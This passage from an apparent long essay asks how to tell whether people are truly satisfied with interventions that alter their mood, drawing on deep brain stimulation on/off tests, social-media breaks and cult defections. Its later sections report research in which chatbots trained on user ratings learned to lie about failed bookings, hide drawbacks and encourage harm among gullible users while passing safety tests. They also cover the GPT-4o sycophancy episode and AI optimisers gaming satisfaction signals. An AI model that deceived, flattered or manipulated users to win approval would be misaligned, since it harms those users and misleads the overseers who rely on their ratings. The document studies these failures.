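The patient could live in a nursing home with the stimulator off, clear-headed but bedridden, or on a psychiatric ward with it on, manic but able to move around reasonably well. His doctors judged him competent to decide while the stimulator was off, so they asked him then. He chose the ward, and they had him legally committed there.

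The patient chose while the current was off, so his answer is much better evidence than anything he said while manic. Pugh points out that the patient had also experienced both conditions, so he didn't have to imagine either.

His choice doesn't show that he was satisfied, because he was choosing between two bad options. He presumably wanted to move and accepted the mania in order to do so. He was also bedridden when he answered, which may have made immobility seem worse than a mania he could only remember. And he might have answered differently a year later. Horstkötter and de Wert (2020), in *Ethical Considerations*, report that for this reason his doctors arranged to turn the stimulation off periodically so that he could review his decision.

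### Asking in both states

Meier and D'Sa want doctors to routinely ask patients who already have a stimulator about other treatment decisions twice, once with the device on and once with it off. In their fictional example, stimulation eases a woman's parkinsonism but lowers her mood, and she then develops bowel cancer. With the device on, she prefers a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove the cancer. She is competent both times, so a surgeon who asked her only once would not discover that her choice depended on the device. Meier and D'Sa call this difference between her choices an on/off discrepancy.

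The doctor asks the patient what she wants, offers to switch the device on or off, waits, and asks again. If the device was on at first, the doctor has to wait until its effects have faded, a period called the washout. If the patient gives the same answer both times, Meier and D'Sa see no need to investigate further.

Checking that a patient gives the same answer with the device on and off is sensible for a choice between two cancer operations. But agreement proves less when the choice is whether to keep the device, because someone who craves it would want to keep it in both states.

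An answer given while the implant is off can still be strong evidence. Suppose, as with the hypothetical questions, that half of inert people have only status quo bias and the implant has stopped the other half from minding anything. After a complete washout, the observer leaves the implant off unless the person asks for it. In this invented example, 85% of satisfied people ask for it back, compared with 40% of those with status quo bias and 25% of those who had stopped minding and now mind again. A request then has a likelihood ratio of 2.6 and raises the estimated probability that Ruth is satisfied from 50% to 72%. Choosing the implant in a forced choice while it was still running raised it only to 57%. If Ruth doesn't ask for it back, the estimate falls to 18%.

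Craving weakens this result. If a quarter of inert people crave the stimulation and 90% of them ask for it back, the likelihood ratio of a request falls to 1.8 and the estimate rises only to 64%.

### Five ways to settle a disagreement

Suppose that while the implant is on, Ruth wants to keep it, but once it has been off for a while, she wants to leave it off. Meier and D'Sa offer five strategies for deciding which answer to follow.

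One strategy is to follow the answer she gives in her usual state. She has those preferences most of the time, and she is most likely to accept the outcome if she is still in that state afterwards. But her usual state may change, for instance if a doctor later has to reduce the current and older preferences come back. A worse problem in Ruth's case is that, after a year with the implant on, her usual state is the one the implant produces, so this strategy lets the implant influence the decision about whether to keep it.

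Another option is to follow Ruth's latest answer. This is roughly what doctors do already, and it gives her the most time to think and gather information. But she may have given that answer in a state she is rarely in. The result also depends on the order of the questions. Ruth gives up the implant if the observer asks her with it on and then off, but keeps it if the observer asks in the reverse order.

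Following her earliest answer is just as arbitrary, and it's the one she will have had the least time to think about. It would also require a change in the law, because under the English rules that Meier and D'Sa use as their model, an earlier decision can't bind a patient who is competent now.

The most ambitious strategy is to confront Ruth in one state with the reasons she gave in the other. The doctor records her reasons word for word while the implant is on, switches it off, waits for the washout, and asks for her decision and reasons again. He then shows her the earlier record and asks whether it changes her mind. Meier and D'Sa expect this to give the most detailed picture, but it takes a lot of a clinician's time. Patients also often can't separate the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning, because the two merge into what feels like a single coherent story.

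A deeper difficulty with this strategy is that Ruth has no neutral position from which to judge, since the implant is always either on or off. If she considers both sets of reasons with it off, she makes the final judgment in the off state. For a fair comparison, the doctor would have to switch it on again and let her reconsider, and her two answers might still differ. Bob, the man in the toy example about conspiracy material, had the same problem. A clinician could try to judge which answer fits Ruth's life story better, but few clinicians know a patient that well. A relative might, but he would bring in his own preferences, and Ruth would have to agree to involve him.

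The last strategy avoids the disagreement by changing the options until Ruth makes the same choice with the implant on and off. In both states, she might agree to run it at half strength, or only on working days. This is attractive when it works, but it depends on which options exist, and Leentjens's patient had no middle setting. A doctor could also produce agreement by removing options until only one plan was left.

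Meier and D'Sa don't rank the strategies, because doing so would require a theory of which preferences are authentic. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* (Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu, 2015) shows how hard such a theory is to build. It describes a hypothetical patient with anorexia who welcomes the changes in her desires while the stimulation is on. When it stops and its effects wear off, she is horrified and withdraws her consent. Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu argue that doctors can't dismiss her withdrawal as a symptom of her illness by just assuming she must really want to get better. They recommend looking at how stable her preferences are over time, both on and off stimulation, without treating either state as her true self. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) develops this into an account of authenticity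 based on a person's values over time.

If Ruth's answer with the implant off differs from her answer with it on, this suggests that her preference depends on the current, and her reasons may show how. If she wants to leave the implant off because she has got used to being without it, she may just have status quo bias. If she is appalled that she let a year go by without calling her brother, the implant had probably stopped her from minding. An observer who only wants to know whether she is satisfied can use this evidence without deciding which answer has authority.

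### A little happier

Stimulators have more than two settings, so a patient can compare several. The Nautilus article about the woman with the thalamic electrode also describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. He had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and they had worked rather well. After he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10 at each.

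| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts, partly to save the battery. The next day, before going home, the man told Synofzik that he felt fine but needed to be "a little happier" in the coming weeks, and asked for a higher voltage. Synofzik refused, explaining that it might be unhealthy to live in permanent rapture and that people need room for their moods to vary. The man gave in. He eventually stopped coming to his check-ups, and nobody at the hospital learned why.

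Denys's patient asked to keep a setting while it was making her happy, whereas this man asked for more current the day after his euphoria had ended. His request is therefore somewhat better evidence of what he wanted in an ordinary mood. But the stimulator was still on at 3 volts, and he could remember scoring 10 the day before. He may have judged sensibly that his life would go better with a slightly higher setting, or he may have wanted another high because he remembered the first. He had also tried 4 volts only during a test session, so he couldn't know whether he would still care about his work or his friends after six weeks at that setting.

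An observer could help to separate these explanations by asking Ruth which setting she prefers with the implant at full strength, at half strength and off, waiting each time for her mood to settle. If she chose the same setting every time, that would suggest a stable preference. If she always chose the current setting, status quo bias would be a better explanation. If she always wanted a little more than she was getting, the observer should worry about craving.

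### How long to wait

The right washout length depends on the condition and on which effect the observer cares about. *Subthalamic deep brain stimulation in Parkinson׳s disease has no significant effect*, a study of people's sense of timing, allowed only five minutes after each change in stimulation, because that is long enough for movement symptoms to return or fade. In dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions, improvement typically takes four to six weeks of stimulation to appear and can continue for six months. Drug half-lives range from a few hours to several weeks, according to Meier and D'Sa, so a test that is practical with a short-acting stimulant may be impractical with a longer-acting drug.

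If the observer asks too early, Ruth will answer while the implant is still affecting her. She may also feel worse for a time than she would without any implant, because her brain has adjusted to a current that is now gone. *Deep brain stimulation of the internal capsule enhances human cognitive control* cites animal research in which stopping long-running stimulation for an hour appeared to cause such a rebound, and clinical studies in which patients slowly relapsed over a week.

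In *Rapid effects of deep brain stimulation reactivation on symptoms and neuroendocrine parameters*, De Koning, Figee and colleagues (2016) studied 15 people during a week with their stimulators off. All had received stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder for more than a year. Their average score on a standard 40-point symptom scale rose from 19.7 to 28.6, and their anxiety and depression scores nearly doubled. When the researchers switched the stimulators back on, the patients' self-rated anxiety fell by 44% within half an hour and by 64% within six hours.

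Someone who had just been through that week would probably say she wanted her stimulator back. That would be a sound judgement for many of these patients, since the device had treated a serious illness. But five of the 15 had improved little over their first year of stimulation, and three of those five also reported that their symptoms more than halved within two hours of reactivation. One participant switched the stimulator off every evening and on again every morning to get the lift. Relief when the current returns is therefore weak evidence that the treatment helps someone in the long run.

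The patients knew when their stimulators were on, so expectation may explain part of the change. Before treatment, the average score for obsessive-compulsive symptoms had been 33.1, so these symptoms were slightly milder after a week without stimulation than they had been originally. An observer could make the same comparison for Ruth if she recorded her mood for a month before getting the implant. If she felt much worse during the pause than she ever did before the implant, that would be a sign of withdrawal, and the observer should wait longer before asking.

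Waiting won't help if the intervention has changed the brain permanently. *Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient After Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a man whose score on the same scale fell from 22 to 3 after three months of stimulation. Three months later he was still well, and a routine check showed that the battery had run out long before without his knowing. Asking him while the device was off wouldn't have revealed what he was like before treatment. He is a single patient, and his illness may have eased for other reasons. But *Exploratory study of the long-term footprint of deep brain stimulation* found changes in animals' brains a month after stimulation ended, at one of the two sites it tested.

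Meier and D'Sa add that prolonged stimulation might eventually make some initially reversible effects permanent, and that doctors should tell patients about this risk. Ruth should therefore have her first pause within weeks of getting the implant, when the pause is most likely to show her what life without the implant is like.

### What the test does to the person

Even a perfect washout wouldn't bring back the earlier Ruth, because she would remember her year of calm. Meier and D'Sa point out that memories of one state may feel different in the other, and that simply having them means a patient never fully returns to her earlier condition. This is partly an advantage, since Ruth can compare two lives she has lived. But she may find restlessness harder to bear after a year without it, whereas before she put up with it because she knew nothing else.

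The test can also be miserable. For *Deep Brain Stimulation in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease*, Stoehr, Pazira and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten men from an American trial. At the start of the trial, and every six months for two years, participants spent a week in a research unit without their medication and with any stimulator switched off. They could stop at any time, but they completed all of these weeks. One man said he needed about another week to recover each time, which led him to step back from his position at work.

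Eleven years after enrolling, when their disease was more advanced, the participants tried again. Six of the nine interviewees who took part ended the week early, and the average time off treatment was 5.2 days. Many said the week made them realise how hard life would be without treatment. They were probably right, but if Ruth also stopped early, an observer would learn less from her answers. People who find the off state hardest are the most likely to stop before the washout is complete, so they give their final answers while distressed and still partly under the influence of the intervention.

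Psychiatric patients are the ones whose moods and motives doctors most want to change. But Meier and D'Sa consider their method less suitable when a stimulator treats a psychiatric illness, because switching off the stimulator may cause extreme distress or make patients a danger to themselves or others.

A competent patient can refuse the test altogether. Doctors may explain and recommend a pause, but Meier and D'Sa insist that doctors can't require one, and that refusing must not affect the patient's right to decide about her treatment. A refusal is also weak evidence of inertia. Satisfied people may refuse because they don't want to feel awful for a week, and inert people may refuse because they don't want to bother. If 50% of satisfied people and 60% of inert people refused, a refusal would lower the estimated chance that a patient is satisfied only from 50% to 45%. Before she gets the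 implant, Ruth could agree to regular pauses, but she would remain free to change her mind.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Brain stimulation studies are small, and most of the patients are seriously ill. Social media also influences people's moods and habits, and economists have paid large numbers of healthy users to stop using it for a while. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections. They asked each user how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks. The median answer was about $100.

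The economists randomly chose some of the 61% who wanted less than $102 and paid them to leave Facebook, while the rest carried on as usual as a control group. Those who left gained about an hour a day and reported slightly higher well-being, though they knew less about the news. About 80% said the break had been good for them. When the economists asked how much they would need to be paid to leave for another four weeks, the people who had been away wanted up to 13% less than the control group. Most went back to Facebook, but several weeks later they were using the app over a fifth less than the control group.

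If people had been using Facebook exactly as much as they thought worthwhile, a month away shouldn't have changed their use much. The results suggest that habit accounted for part of their use. However, a 13% fall leaves most of the value intact, so the experiment gives no reason to think that most of these users were inert. The experiment also excluded the 39% who wanted the most money to leave. Some of them may have valued Facebook highly for good reasons, such as running a business on it, while others may have been badly addicted.

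A shorter break had the opposite effect on the price. In *The Economic Effects of Facebook* (2020), Roberto Mosquera and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 1,700 people, some of whom stayed off Facebook for a week. Participants valued a week of Facebook at $67 on average. Those who stayed off reported being less depressed, yet they valued Facebook more afterwards than before. The researchers suggest that these participants had missed useful information or that Facebook may be addictive. The length of the break may not explain why the two experiments had different results, since they used different people and procedures, but the results are what we would expect if a week is long enough to miss Facebook and a month is long enough to get used to being without it.

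Neither break restored life before Facebook, because the participants' friends were still using it. Pausing Ruth's implant would likewise restore only her mood.

### How people leave religious movements

Persuasion can't be switched off, but researchers have asked people who left the groups that persuaded them how they view the experience. The sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had chosen to leave one of three controversial religious movements, including the Unification Church and Hare Krishna. In *Post-Involvement Attitudes of Voluntary Defectors from Controversial New Religious Movements* (1984), he reported that 67% considered themselves wiser for the experience, and only 9% said the group had duped or brainwashed them.

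People who left in other ways judged their groups more harshly. James Lewis surveyed 154 former members of such groups for *Reconstructing the "Cult" Experience* (1986). Of these, 89 had left without counselling against the group, 29 had accepted such counselling, and 36 had been forcibly deprogrammed, which typically meant that people hired by the family held a member and argued against the group's beliefs. Those who had no counselling were the least negative. Those who had been forcibly deprogrammed were the most likely to say that the group had deceived and brainwashed them. Trudy Solomon's earlier survey of 100 former members of the Unification Church similarly found that those who had contact with anti-cult organisations were more likely to believe the church had brainwashed them.

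All of these people were out of their groups when they answered, so being out can't explain the differences. One explanation is that deprogrammers and counsellors taught former members how to interpret what had happened to them. Another is that families were more likely to intervene when a group was treating someone badly, in which case the harsher judgments may have been accurate. How people left was not random, so the surveys can't separate these explanations. They also left out everyone who was still a member, including people who had left and gone back.

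Other people's explanations could also influence how Ruth interprets a restless afternoon. As the implant is switched off, a nurse might tell her that her old illness is about to return, or her brother might tell her that she is finally herself again.

### Whoever holds the switch

Horstkötter and de Wert observe that a patient taking pills can skip or change a dose without asking anyone, while a patient with a stimulator depends largely on doctors for its settings. Ruth has her undo button, but the company could still control any pause used to gather official evidence. It could then get the answer it wanted without altering the implant's ordinary effects.

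The company could cut the current abruptly and ask Ruth the next morning, when withdrawal is at its worst. It could choose a week in November when she has a deadline. Suppose that under these conditions 97% of satisfied people and 90% of inert people ask for the implant back. The likelihood ratio falls from 2.6 to 1.08, and a request raises the estimated probability that Ruth is satisfied from 50% to only 52%. The company could also ask her before the effects had faded and report her answer as if they had. It could have the implant restart automatically, so that she would have to object to stop it, or delay the first pause until the changes in her brain were unlikely to reverse.

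Someone who wanted Ruth to give up the implant could manipulate the pause as well. Her brother could take her to a concert on the first evening, stay with her all week, and ask her on Sunday whether she had missed the implant.

To prevent this, Ruth should settle the arrangements before she gets the implant. A doctor with no ties to the company could gradually lower the current until the implant is off, then wait until her mood has been steady for a week before asking anything. The doctor could ask again two weeks later, while the implant is still off, and compare both answers with her mood diary from before the operation. If Ruth agreed, the doctor could also keep the exact date of the pause from her, so that she didn't spend the first day expecting to feel terrible. She would probably notice the change before long, but by then she might have said something useful, for example by complaining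 to her cello teacher about her job for the first time in a year.

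## What AI systems do when user satisfaction is the target

In most of the manipulations described so far, someone at the company decided to mislead an observer. An AI system can produce similar results without anyone planning them if its developers train it to satisfy users and judge its success by what users report.

### How training can change the rater

Developers first train a language model on large amounts of text and then adjust it with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this second stage, in which developers give the model a prompt, score its responses with several reward signals, and update the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some reward signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it.

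Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot whether she should ring her brother after a quarrel. One reply points out that she started it, and another tells her she has every right to be angry. If 60% of people in her position would give the first reply a thumbs-up and 75% would give one to the second, training on those ratings makes the second reply more common. Training uses only the ratings, so it has this effect whether people liked the reply because it helped them or because it flattered them.

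A system can also get better ratings by changing the person who gives them. In the toy example about Bob, the system accepted one very bad rating because every later rating from the influenced Bob was high. Training on single replies wouldn't reward that tradeoff, but training on whole conversations or on whether people come back next month could.

Training a chatbot to satisfy users makes their ratings less informative. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the people it helps give it a thumbs-up, as do 50% of those it doesn't help. A thumbs-up then raises the estimated probability that the chatbot helped from 50% to 62%. If further training raises the two rates to 85% and 82%, the average score improves, but a thumbs-up raises the estimate only from 50% to 51%.

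### Simulated users who were easy to please

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this mechanism on a small, safety-trained language model. Other language models played the users and supplied the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

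In one setting, users asked a chatbot for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and they tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

Another setting is closer to Ruth's case, because the chatbot affected what users did and then received their ratings. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

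The researchers also tested whether the chatbot would treat some users differently. In therapy-like conversations, users said they wanted to do things like take drugs or steal. Most gave better ratings to sound advice, but a minority, whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave better ratings to encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice. At that share, a company that checked the conversations of 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of seeing none from the minority.

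The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led the chatbot to learn subtler manipulation.

The main limitation is that Williams and colleagues built the incentive into the simulated ratings. They accept that these ratings don't represent real users in general, and that the advice setting in particular is unrealistic. Real users also don't come with a description that mentions their gullibility, although they may reveal a lot over months of conversation. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to identify and exploit users who reward manipulation, but not how many such users there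 are.

### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem occurred in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and it completed the release the next day. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them too much. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

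OpenAI's update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of models trained with and without the ratings, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

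Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. According to the technology news site The Decoder, which summarises New York Times reporting, users had come back more often to this version, and the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. The people who examined the model's behaviour noticed a problem that did not show up in the signals from users.

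### Flattery, trust and coming back

Experiments can show whether flattery itself raises approval. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either endorsed what the person had done or disapproved of it. The endorsing chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

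People who talked to the endorsing chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make other repairs. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. If Ruth had discussed her brother with this chatbot, the company might have recorded her as satisfied even as she became less likely to ring him.

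In a related experiment with 801 participants, some read a reply they believed came from a person, and others read the same reply labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants trusted the reply less when it was labelled as AI, but the sycophantic reply influenced both groups about equally. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for warnings about the chatbot.

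The experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, so their participants may have disliked criticism more than they liked flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that challenged the user and one that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. When 500 people tried all three without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, more than the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

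In a separate three-week trial, the same team randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 for those with the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot's users were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, although they spent no less time with other people. The statistical analysis suggests they were less satisfied because the chatbot had come to compare so well with their friends and family. This result was exploratory.

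Even so, the result is awkward for anyone who measures benefit by asking people how satisfied they are. If Ruth's company compared her rating of its chatbot with her rating of her friends, the chatbot might score well partly because it had lowered her opinion of her friends.

### When people don't want more flattery

The best evidence that approval doesn't always rise with flattery comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). If it did, training on approval would make chatbots ever more sycophantic. In the study, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before deciding, they talked for a few minutes to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning, or used no chatbot.

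Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower, by 0.07 points out of 5 for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though that difference could be due to chance. These effects are tiny, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if people simply preferred flattery.

The ordinary chatbot also improved people's decisions, even though it too was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, but it mentioned enough on the other side to bring people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The chatbot also made people's answers more accurate on questions that had a correct answer.

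The more sycophantic chatbot, for which the supporting share was 77%, did not push people apart or bring them together. It tended to reduce errors less than the ordinary chatbot, but it made people more certain that they had decided well. A company that measured its chatbot's benefit by users' confidence would therefore have preferred the more sycophantic version.

Approval may rise as a chatbot becomes more agreeable and then level off, which would help reconcile these results with the earlier ones. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with a more sycophantic one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) covers a wider range of agreeableness in a single study. Its participants rated their satisfaction with an objective chatbot at 3.76 on average and with a baseline version at 4.41, but they didn't rate two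 sycophantic versions significantly differently from the baseline. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be about as agreeable as users want. All 54 of the other models they tested favoured the user's side, with no clear trend since 2024.

The subject of the conversation may matter as well. People discussing a tax estimate want the right answer, and in many of the tasks a good decision earned them money. Someone who has quarrelled with her brother may mostly want to hear that she was right. Conlon and Schwardmann say that flattery could have stronger effects when people's identity or pride is involved. The conversations in their experiment also lasted at most four minutes, so it can't show what people come to want after months with a flattering companion.

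### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people liked a chatbot separately from how much they wanted to continue with it. The distinction matters because craving can keep people using something they no longer enjoy. In this longer trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship by, for example, claiming feelings, sharing things about itself and showing an interest in the user. They added an adjustable amount of a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics.

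The study measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting by asking them each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth conversation the advantage was only 4 points, because people had come to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. Sadness at parting rose in every group, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Those who had used these versions were also more eager to seek AI companionship in future.

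Four weeks of relationship-seeking by the AI made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. People liked a moderately warm version most and became most attached to it, which again suggests that approval rises only up to a point and then falls.

The researchers also sorted participants by how their own scores had changed over the month.

| | Wanted it more | Did not want it more |
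|---|---|---|
| Liked it more | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liked it less | 23.0% | 18.1% |

About one in three of the people who came to want the chatbot more also came to like it less, so their growing attachment didn't reflect growing enjoyment. But if both scores had drifted at random, about a quarter of all participants would have shown this pattern, so the 23% who did isn't alarming by itself. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one additional person wanted it more while liking it less. Among people who also discussed personal matters, the figure was one in 11. Kirk and colleagues don't regard this pattern as addiction, and most participants didn't show it.

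A month may be too short to reveal harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other humans. This study had no random assignment, so loneliness may have led people to the chatbot rather than the reverse. It also lost almost two-thirds of its participants. The analysis adjusted for this, but the missing people may still have fared quite differently.

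### Ratings and lost autonomy

Experiments leave open whether people reward harmful influence in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, used AI classifiers to search conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude for three risks to users' autonomy. Users might come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or act in a way that didn't reflect their values. In one cluster of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to romantic partners and sent Claude's text unchanged.

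Severe cases were rare. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe risk, a distorted view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

To see how these risks related to user approval, the researchers used a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall.

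Users gave fewer thumbs-up than average when a conversation contained signs that they had already acted against their values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't their own. Many of them had expressed regret, for instance after sending a message that the chatbot wrote. However, the classifiers partly relied on regret to detect these harms, so we would expect low ratings.

Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs-up than average. In one cluster of about 50 cases, people had accepted elaborate conspiracy theories, and most went on believing them. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. People who don't know a chatbot has misled them have no reason to give it a thumbs-down, just as an inert Ruth has no reason to press her button.

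These data can't show that people prefer to lose autonomy. Users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that left more of the decision to them. Someone in a crisis might have been grateful for any patient listener. But the pattern was similar across topics, so higher ratings for certain topics, such as relationships, don't seem to fully explain it.

A further test by Sharma and colleagues suggests that developers can weaken the link between user ratings and a model's behaviour. Developers often train a separate preference model to predict which responses people would favour, and use its scores as a reward. The test used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, and 360 invented prompts that invited the chatbot to take over a decision. Selecting responses by the preference model's scores didn't much change how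 often the chatbot did so. The preference model therefore didn't share the bias in the raw ratings, but it didn't correct the behaviour either.

High ratings and frequent return visits are weak evidence that present chatbots benefit their users, particularly in conversations about personal matters. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that a popular chatbot must be harming its users. Many people get accurate information from chatbots and enjoy using them, and developers don't train on approval alone.

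### From conversation to mood

All of these chatbots influenced people through words, which a user can doubt, grow bored with or show to a friend. Many participants in the month-long trial did grow bored. The relationship-seeking versions left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation than the cold ones did (by about 2.5 points), but this benefit shrank over the month.

None of these studies gave an AI system control of a drug or a stimulator, so none tested an intervention that alters mood directly. The chatbot could flatter participants, misinform them or make them attached to it, but it couldn't switch off their boredom or irritation. An implant might do that, and a system that controlled it could raise the current whenever the effect began to fade. The studies may therefore greatly underestimate how far such a system could change its users' ratings.

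The risk also depends on whether the ratings affect the setting. If a doctor set the current for Ruth's implant once and never changed it, the device could not use her later ratings to learn what pleases her. A system that adjusted the current to improve her ratings would be more like the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained, except that it could change her mood directly instead of through words. A system trained to maximise well-being ratings would have chosen 4 volts for the German patient in Tübingen, who rated his well-being at 10 at that setting, but he and his neurologist settled on 3.

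## Whether the signals stay informative when the AI can shape them

Suppose the company gives an AI system control of Ruth's implant. An independent body checks all five signals after a year, and training rewards the system whenever the body concludes that a user is satisfied. This rewards the system for producing all five signals, whether or not Ruth is doing well. It looks safer than training on her ratings because five signals are harder to produce than one rating.

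### How an AI could spoil a signal

The system could shape the signals most directly by influencing Ruth herself. It could adjust the current, or talk to her every evening, until she starts more projects, praises the implant in private and says she would choose it again. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create, so people's choices aren't always independent evidence of their welfare.

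The system could also leave Ruth as she is and influence the people and records the body relies on. It might talk to her brother until he stops worrying, or write the summary of her diary that the body reads.

The remaining way for the system to shape the signals is to select among interventions, which it can do without lying or contacting users' friends. Suppose it tries many stimulation patterns and keeps those whose users pass the checks. If some pattern happens to leave people inert but talkative about their old ambitions, the search may settle on it, even though neither the system nor the company has detected that these users are inert.

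Strict checks don't prevent this. Suppose a pattern that really satisfies people passes half the time, while one that makes them inert passes only 2% of the time. The system tries patterns in random order and keeps the first that passes. If one pattern in ten is good, the one it keeps has a 74% chance of being good. If only one in a thousand is good, the chance is 2.4%, because there are so many bad patterns that one will probably pass by luck first. The body sees a pass in both cases. The number of patterns tried would be a better clue, since it would average about 15 in the first case and 49 in the second.

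### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. People usually shorten this to "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

The mildest form is regressional. If a score equals real satisfaction plus random error, choosing the highest score tends to choose a large error too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Suppose real satisfaction and error are independent, both follow bell curves across patterns, and satisfaction has twice the variance of error. If a pattern scores 30 points above average, its real satisfaction is expected to be only 20 points above average. Every imperfect measure has this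 problem, but choosing by score still helps.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call a case like this benign. Among the very highest scores, the correlation between the score and the goal falls towards zero, but the goal keeps rising. They also construct a case with occasional enormous errors, in which raising the score lowers the goal to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds that if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme successes, the score and the goal move in opposite directions among the top scores. With an implant, the worry is that some rare pattern would make people call everything wonderful, and a search for the highest score would be very likely to choose it.

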